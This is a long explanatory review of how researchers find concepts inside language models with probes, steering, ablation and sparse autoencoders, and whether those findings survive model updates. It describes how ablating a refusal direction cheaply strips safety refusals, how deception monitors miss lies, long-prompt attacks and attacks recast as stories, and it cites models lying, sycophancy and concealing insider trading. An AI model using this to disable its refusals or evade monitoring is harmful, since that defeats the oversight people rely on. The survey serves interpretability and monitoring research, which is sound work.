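# Finding internal representations in language models, and whether the findings outlast model updates

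## What is an internal representation, and what counts as a new model version?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary for how likely it is to come next. It computes these scores through many layers of arithmetic, and billions of stored numbers, called weights, determine what that arithmetic does. Developers choose the training procedure that sets the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

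Interpretability is the attempt to find out what language models have learned. Much of it involves looking for internal representations, which are patterns in a model's intermediate numbers that carry information about a concept, such as whether a text is in French or whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. Researchers make each finding on one set of weights. Developers then compress those weights, train them further or replace them, and the finding may no longer hold.

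### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given the input "The capital of France is", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, we assume each of the five words is one token. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then keeps updating the vector at each of the five positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

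In each layer, attention heads then move information between positions. For example, they can add information from "capital" and "France" to the vector at "is". The layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds its own output vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. The simplest such function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) surveys research suggesting that MLPs work somewhat like lookup tables for facts, so the step from "capital" and "France" to Paris probably happens largely in the MLPs.

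Every component adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so an early layer's contribution stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at "is" into one score per vocabulary token. A good model gives "Paris" one of the highest scores.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so reading its residual stream once per layer for a five-token sentence gives 480 activations.

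The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. The 300th entry of a residual stream vector therefore has no meaning by itself. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which singles out those particular axes. So it makes sense to ask what a neuron stands for, though the answer may be messy.

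### Concepts as directions

If single entries mean little, a concept may instead be represented by a direction, which is a fixed vector in the space of activations. The projection of an activation onto a direction of length one measures how far the activation points along that direction. We compute it by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For an activation of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If that direction represents "this text is about France", a larger projection should mean that the text is more about France.

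The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode many concepts this way. *Do You CARE to Generalize* (2026) gives it as a formula for the activation *h*:

*h* = *b* + α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + αₖ*v*ₖ

Here *b* is a constant, each *v* is the direction for one concept, and each α is the amount of that concept in the input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its activation should be a sum of directions for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England, a one-sided win, and so on.

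One reason to think models represent concepts as directions is their architecture. Each layer reads from the residual stream through linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction. A concept stored in a more complicated form would take several layers to extract. Older evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Tools that assume directions also often work. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count this as support for a weak version of the hypothesis, that models represent some concepts linearly. The strong version, that they represent all concepts linearly, is false for at least some models. Even where linearity holds, one direction may not be enough. For example, models can arrange the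 days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

The word "linear" can also refer to two different claims. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate linear storage (the activation is a sum of concept directions) from linear access (a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers the amount of each concept). Linear storage does not guarantee linear access. Suppose there are *m* possible concepts and at most *k* of them appear in any one text. Garg and colleagues prove that linear access to all *m* concepts is possible with a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m*, and that this is close to the minimum. A nonlinear method of reading the concepts needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions. For a fixed *k*, both numbers grow logarithmically with *m*, so a layer could in principle hold far more concepts than it has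 dimensions.

### More concepts than dimensions

Superposition is the hypothesis that language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly so. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one concept slightly raises the reading for others, which is called interference. If each concept is rare, overlapping concepts seldom occur together, so interference has little effect.

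In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than a layer has dimensions. They trained networks to compress a handful of artificial features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest when the features were present most of the time. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones along overlapping directions.

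*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest possible case of superposition, in which a single number stores two concepts. Each concept is either present (1) or absent (0), and the number is their difference, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A value of 1 means only the first concept is present, −1 means only the second is, and 0 means neither or both. If each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs, both appear together in only one input in 10,000, so 0 almost always means neither. A ReLU readout then recovers about 99% of the variation in each concept, while the best linear readout recovers only half. A poor score from a linear method therefore does not show that a concept is missing.

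Researchers proposed superposition partly to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. Such neurons seem to be common. According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, but the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them (under 2%).

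Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two concepts each have their own neuron and the pair of directions is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles and do not overlap. Researchers still dispute whether large models rely on superposition as heavily as the toy networks did, partly because Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got further with plain neurons than the hypothesis would suggest.

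### Readable, used, and correctly described

Suppose a researcher runs a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones through a model, then trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the model's activations. If the probe scores well on requests it has not seen, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. The experiment does not show that this information represents harmfulness rather than something correlated with it, or that the model uses it when refusing.

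The probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to show that it uses a representation. For example, they can record activations while the model processes "The capital of Italy is" and paste them into the run on "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the pasted activations carried information the model uses. Steering (adding a direction to the activations) and ablation (removing it) test for use in the same way.

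Neither kind of evidence settles whether "harmfulness" is the right description. The harmful requests in the collection may also have been blunter, and the direction may track bluntness instead. Adding it might still change how often the model refuses, so the direction would be readable and used but wrongly named. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which people gave very different meanings to the same directions depending on which dataset the example sentences came from. There may also be no good name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow that some of a model's concepts have no natural human description.

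Shi and colleagues divide the evidence more finely, into six levels. A finding reaches the lowest level if some method of reading the activations does better than a guess made without them. Few findings reach the highest level, which requires an account of the mechanism that predicts the results of interventions not used to construct it.

### Four kinds of new version

A model version, in the sense that matters here, is any changed set of weights. There are four main ways to get one.

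- A compressed copy. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. The aim is to leave behaviour as it was.
- A fine-tuned derivative. Someone takes a finished model and trains it further for a purpose. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does this cheaply by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones that act as a correction to them. Post-training is the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, often with fine-tuning on human preferences.
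- A later training checkpoint. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and a later snapshot from the same run has learned from more data.
- A separately trained successor. The developer starts again from random weights, often with different data, more layers and longer vectors.

The boundaries are not sharp, since post-training runs have checkpoints too, but the large difference is between a successor and the rest. A compressed copy, a derivative and a later checkpoint all descend from the weights on which the researcher made the finding, so there is at least some reason to hope that directions stay roughly where they were. A successor does not inherit the older model's coordinates, so its axes have no fixed relation to the older model's, even if the two are the same size. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers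 must show that a geometric finding is stable across random starting points and training runs before they attribute it to anything broader than the run they studied.

### Three ways a finding can last

"The finding survived the update" can mean that the original probe still works, or only that the model still represents the concept in a way that an adjusted probe can read. The rotation from earlier shows the difference. Suppose a probe reads a concept along the direction (1, 0), and an update only rotates the residual stream by 90 degrees and adjusts the matrices to match. The model behaves exactly as before, but the concept now lies along (0, 1), so the old probe reads zero however strongly the concept is present. If the probe is rotated by the same 90 degrees, it works as well as before.

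A finding lasts in the strongest sense if the same tool works unchanged on a new version of the model, as when a probe trained on one version works on another without retraining. In a weaker sense, it lasts if the tool works after a minor repair, which involves running the same unlabelled text through both versions, fitting a map between their activations, and using that map to apply the old tool to the new version. Real updates are unlikely to simply rotate the representations, and how far they move them has to be measured.

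Yao and colleagues note that the repair differs for steering vectors and linear probe weights, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. If the new activations equal the old ones multiplied by a matrix *A*, a steering vector *v* becomes *Av*, while a probe's weights *w* become *A*⁻ᵀ*w*, the inverse transpose of *A* times *w*. The two rules are the same if *A* is a pure rotation, but not if it stretches the activations. For example, if activations double in size, the steering vector has to double and the probe's weights have to halve.

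A finding lasts in the weakest sense if only the general claim still holds. The new model also represents the concept along some direction, but finding that direction requires new labelled examples and a new probe. If the new model has longer vectors, this may be the most one can hope for at first, because the old probe has the wrong number of weights and cannot run. Evidence for the general claim is not evidence that the old probe still works, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work on intermediate checkpoints in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pre-training. Some linear probe therefore works at each later checkpoint, but it need not be the same probe each time.

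For someone who monitors a deployed model, these differences determine how much work each update brings. A company might run a probe on live traffic to flag signs of deception. Such a monitor can be useful on fairly modest evidence. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a method unable to tell a model recognising deception from a model engaging in it would still catch the second case, though it would also raise false alarms. But the readout has to keep working, and a failure is easy to miss because a broken probe still returns a score for every request. If the direction has moved, those scores may stay low. If the old probe works unchanged, the company only has to confirm that on a test set. If the probe can be repaired, the company needs some unlabelled text and computing time for each release. If the probe has to be rebuilt, the company needs fresh labelled examples and a new round of validation.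 Until those are ready, the updated model runs either without that monitor or with one the company has no reason to trust.

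## How do researchers look for a concept they have already named?

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model represents the harmfulness of a request. The company already has the concept and can collect examples of it, so it needs to find the matching pattern in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues call this approach concept-based interpretability. They contrast it with reverse engineering, in which researchers split a network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. Starting from a concept takes little more than labelled text and some arithmetic, but researchers can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for.

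### Training a linear probe

A linear probe scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four concepts before testing them on modified models, and the procedure is typical:

1. Collect labelled prompts. Duan used up to 500 per class and removed exact duplicates.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activation at one layer. Duan read the last token, where attention can have gathered information from the whole prompt.
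3. Fit the classifier on 70% of the prompts.
4. Test it on the other 30%. Prompts that share a template have to stay on the same side of the split, or the probe could score well by recognising the template.

The usual classifier is logistic regression, which turns an activation *h* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *w* is the list of weights, *w*·*h* is the weighted sum, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and *w* is then the probe's direction.

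Researchers mostly report the AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On unmodified models, Duan's probes had a median AUC of 0.95 for harmful requests and 0.85 for personal information.

The researcher also has to decide which tokens in a text to read. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared several options on the open chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes for high-stakes conversations, where the model's actions could have serious real-world consequences, reached AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 on real conversations when they used every token and 0.69 when they read only the last. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the last token worked best. The sycophantic and candid replies in that dataset followed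 a template and usually differed only in the final word, so averaging over all the tokens diluted the difference.

### The difference between two averages

A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations of each class and subtract one average from the other. Suppose activations have only two entries, harmful prompts average (3, 1), and harmless prompts average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length gives the direction *r* = (1, 0). A new prompt with activation (2.5, 4) projects to 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5. The class averages project to 3 and 1, so the new prompt is above the midpoint of 2, on the harmful side.

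Logistic regression can find a different direction from the one between the class averages, even on the same data. Say the harmful prompts are (5, 3) and (1, −1), and the harmless ones are (3, 3) and (−1, −1). The averages are as before, but both entries now rise and fall together with something irrelevant, perhaps the length of the prompt. Along (1, 0), the direction between the averages, one harmful prompt scores 1 and one harmless prompt scores 3, so that pair is in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.75. Logistic regression finds weights proportional to (1, −1), which cancel the irrelevant variation and separate the classes perfectly.

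The direction that better detects a concept may not be the better one to add to the model. Moving an activation along (1, −1) also lowers its second entry, even though the average second entry is the same for harmful and harmless prompts.

### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation:

*h*′ = *h* + *a* *r*

With *a* = 2, the harmless average becomes (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 1), which is the harmful average. If the model uses this direction to decide whether to refuse, it should now treat a harmless request like a harmful one.

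Ablation subtracts the projection:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*r*) *r*

The harmful average has a projection of 3, so ablation turns it into (3, 1) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). The harmless average also becomes (0, 1). The two averages are now identical, so later layers cannot use this direction to distinguish them.

Bajwa and Poesio tested how well each direction detected a concept and how well it steered the model. For deception and high-stakes conversations, logistic regression detected best on new data and the difference of means steered best. For sycophancy, the difference of means detected best and logistic regression steered best, but they never steered with the last-token direction that had detected sycophancy best.

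"Steered best" refers mainly to how far steering moved the model's yes-or-no answer when the researchers asked whether a transcript showed the behaviour. On real conversations, adding twice the gap between the class averages moved that answer by 1.34 times the normal difference between low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts. When the model wrote its own replies under the same steering, a second model's rating of how strongly they showed the behaviour rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. Large additions also make the text less coherent. On arithmetic questions, adding half the gap along the sycophancy direction left replies with a coherence rating of 9.2 out of 10, and adding twice the gap reduced it to 1.

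### The refusal direction

The best-known direction of this kind comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all trained to refuse harmful requests.

For each model, the researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the tokens that the chat format inserts after the user's instruction. At every combination of layer and token position, they computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions, which gave them a candidate vector. They then used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose the vector that best removed refusal when ablated and caused refusal when added, without changing much else.

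They then ablated the chosen direction at every layer and position while the models answered 100 new harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these, but the ablated models refused less often and produced unsafe answers. Llama-3 8B, for instance, wrote a defamatory article claiming that a president was addicted to heroin. Adding the vector at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

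Researchers can also make ablation permanent by replacing every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with *W* − *r* *r*ᵀ*W*, after which no component can write along *r*. Arditi and colleagues put the cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 14B complied with 84%. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 23% under its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but with 80% when that prompt was removed. In the largest model of each family, the edit changed scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points, but lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 1 to 3.5 points.

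The effect is specific to the refusal direction and does not result from just any large disturbance. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, repeated the experiment in 11 models, mainly to test whether the direction could be transferred from one model to another. In ten of them, adding the model's own refusal direction at a suitable strength made the model refuse at least half of a set of harmless prompts. Random directions of the same size, including ones at right angles to the refusal direction, produced about 1% of that effect or less. When the researchers ablated a model's own direction, a safety classifier flagged 53% of the answers to harmful prompts as unsafe, compared with 6% to 8% when they ablated random directions or nothing.

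It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and said the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training) could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

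Models also have more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all positive combinations of a few basis vectors. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they covered.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those concerning crime, hate speech, incomplete questions, and questions that treated the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding almost any of them made the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, and the refusals differed mainly in their wording.

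After ablation removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories. Among harmful prompts that Gemma had refused, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal reversed at most 14% of the refusals, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81%.

"A single direction" is a fairly accurate description of how refusal can be controlled, but a poor description of how the model represents it. The various refusal directions overlap, so pushing hard along any one of them also pushes along whatever they share. Successful steering with one vector is therefore weak evidence that the concept has only one dimension.

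### What a high probe score leaves open

A probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie probe for a small Qwen model. The probe was trained on geography questions and scored a perfect 1.0 on science and history. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe could have learned to recognise the game. Testing it on new subjects could not rule this out, because the prompt template stayed the same.

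Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found a direction that scored well as a lie detector but was detecting the words "I do not know". In one of their datasets, Llama-3.3-70B denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it can answer. To find the direction, they asked the model to play characters who deny knowledge and characters who answer honestly, and took the difference between the average activations. The direction had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.91. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials, and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. The score stayed high because only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials.

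The other possibility is that the model contains the information but does not use it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found directions in Llama-3.3-70B that separated true from false statements across many domains at once. Steering along one of these general directions slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one domain raised its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. The general direction may therefore play no part in how the model produces true answers, even though it is good for detecting truth.

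Researchers use several controls to rule out false findings. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed giving every word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its score reflects its capacity to memorise more than it reflects the model. Even linear probes can memorise. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 entries, so a linear probe trained on 1,000 examples can almost always fit any set of labels. Testing on held-out prompts reveals most of this memorisation, but not if the same words appear in both the training and test data.

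Random directions give another baseline, which can be surprisingly high. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 of them on the dataset of denied knowledge. The middle 95% of scores extended up to an AUC of 0.926, probably because nearly all the lies share the wording of a denial and most honest answers do not. A broader version of their role-play direction scored 0.912 on the same dataset, which is high, but some of the random directions scored higher.

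They then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Their three main role-play directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, still within the random range, which now ended at 0.733. They built another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, inserting the same scripted denials after both. It scored 0.793, above the random range. This is some evidence that the model represents whether it knows the answer, though the lies and the honest denials still followed different questions. The result also held on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

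### New kinds of data on the same model

The most demanding routine control is to test a probe on a different kind of data from its training data. Early results were encouraging. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a deception probe on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests such as a model concealing insider trading. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic text. These averaged an AUC above 0.91 on six outside datasets and used about a millionth of the computation needed to ask another language model.

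Wider tests in 2026 found much larger drops:

| Study | Model | Concept | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on new kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Deception | 1.00 | 0.99 on one set, at best 0.71 on another |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | High stakes | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Truth | above 0.95 | about 0.55 on sycophantic lies |
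| Al Zami and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Lying | 0.98 | 0.73 on average |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Deception | at least 0.99 on nine of ten sets | 0.69 on average |

A probe's average score can hide datasets on which it does worse than guessing. In Natarajan and colleagues' tests, the standard deception probe scored 0.374 on one dataset, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on cases where the user had asked for false statements, so a true statement went against the request. That probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

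Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions in the training data explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the layer and the choice of facts explained less than 3% each. The best all-purpose wording raised the average AUC from 0.69 to 0.72. Using the best wording for each dataset would have given 0.80, but this is an upper limit because they chose those wordings after seeing the results. They conclude that developers should train probes for particular kinds of deception.

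Ying and colleagues are more hopeful about a general probe, because one they trained on all their domains together worked well on each of them. A general direction therefore exists, even though training on a single domain does not find it. Model size may matter too. The 0.71 in the table comes from a dataset on which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.96 with a 70-billion-parameter model. But size cannot be the whole explanation, since two of the studies with large drops used a model that big.

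A good AUC can overstate how useful a probe is as an alarm. Al Zami and colleagues' probe ranked the denied-knowledge lies well, with an AUC of 0.936, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, it caught none of the 139 lies. AUC only compares lies with honest answers from the same dataset, so the ranking can be good even when the whole dataset scores too low to cross the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, against 55% for the best language model they tried. They suggest using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a model that needs more compute. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run also improved the probe noticeably.

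A probe can fail just because a prompt is long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of code. A 100-token request among 900,000 tokens contributes only about 0.01% of the average. They then trained a more flexible, nonlinear probe that used the highest score from any short window of tokens instead of the overall average. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. The work informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini. But the improved probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

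## Can sparse autoencoders find concepts nobody named, and do the results hold up?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation from one layer of a language model as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers call these entries features and work out what each one might stand for by looking at the texts on which it is active.

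Researchers originally hoped that an SAE's dictionary would match the concepts the model really uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and who thought such a list might let them check that a model would never lie. Later tests have mostly counted against that hope, though SAEs may still be useful for more modest purposes.

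### Encoder, sparse code and decoder

The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list *z* with one number per feature:

*z* = ReLU(*W* *h* + *c*)

Each row of *W* holds the weights for one feature, and *c* holds one constant for each. A single feature's encoder is therefore much like a linear probe, except that nobody chose what it should detect. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are not zero:

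*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant and each *d* is a feature's direction, usually scaled to length one. This is the formula of the linear representation hypothesis, with learned directions in place of the true ones. The number of features, *m*, is much larger than the number of dimensions. For example, a typical SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 features for activations with 2,304 dimensions.

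Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small, averaged over many millions of activations:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by *λ*. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every activation, and any one feature would be unlikely to correspond to a concept.

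Newer SAEs often replace the penalty with a rule for which features stay active. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest entries of *z* and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* entries per activation across a batch, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero when its value falls below a threshold learned for that feature.

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions: *d*₁ = (1, 0) for sport, *d*₂ = (0, 1) for France, and *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for the Tour de France. Let the constants be zero, and let the encoder use the same three directions as its weights. For the activation (3, 4), the weighted sums are 3, 4, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If *k* = 1, the encoder keeps only the largest, so *z* = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activation exactly. For the activation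 (4, 4), the sums are 4, 4, and 5.6. The decoder returns 5.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.36, 4.48), and the squared error is 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64.

The code (3, 4, 0) would also rebuild (3, 4) exactly, using sport and France. For a TopK SAE with *k* = 2, the training objective favours neither code. A sparsity penalty favours the Tour de France code, because 5 is less than 3 + 4. The activation alone doesn't determine which description is right, so the answer depends partly on the training rule. The ambiguity is worse when two concepts always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method that only tries to reconstruct activations can reliably separate such concepts without further assumptions.

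### How features get their names

A trained SAE returns numbered features without descriptions. There are far too many to read by hand, so researchers usually have another language model describe them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini for a short description of what they have in common, such as "math expressions".
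3. Assemble 100 test passages. The feature is active on 50 of them, at varying strengths, and inactive on the other 50, which are random.
4. Give the description to a separate GPT-4o-mini and ask it to predict which passages activate the feature.

In this test, called detection, the score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. In simulation, which costs more, the judge predicts the feature's strength on each token, and the score depends on the correlation between the predicted and real values.

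A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, not that the model uses the feature. A description that is too broad can also get a high score, because random passages are easy to rule out. For example, "legal text" would probably score well for a feature that is active only on court citations.

### The results of 2023 and 2024

Heap and colleagues trace sparse coding to Olshausen and Field, who used it in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to small language models in 2023, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Features in this early work included ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, researchers scaled the method up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and Google DeepMind released Gemma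 Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models.

The most famous feature came from Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had trained the SAE only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

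To hold a feature *f* at a value *α*, researchers replace *z*_f with *α*, decode, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The result simplifies to

*h*′ = *h* + (*α* − *z*_f) *d*_f

This is ordinary steering, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was. The Golden Gate experiment is good evidence that this particular direction can be both read and used to control the model, but weak evidence about the millions of other features in the same dictionary.

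### Trained dictionaries against random ones

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When every feature was equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems true in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variation. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most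 common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the true directions.

The researchers then turned to real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which one part stayed random:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so chance largely determines which texts activate each feature.
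- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features. The ranges cover two ways of drawing the random vectors.

| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
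| Gemma 2 2B, soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B, frozen decoder | 0.43–0.57 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.55–0.56 |
| Gemma 2 2B, frozen encoder | 0.11–0.48 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, fully trained | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, soft-frozen decoder | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, frozen decoder | 0.27–0.43 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, frozen encoder | 0.41–0.42 | 0.68–0.71 | 0.48–0.49 |

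Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that feature predicts the concept, with 0.5 being the accuracy of guessing. Random directions score close to learned ones on this test because, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

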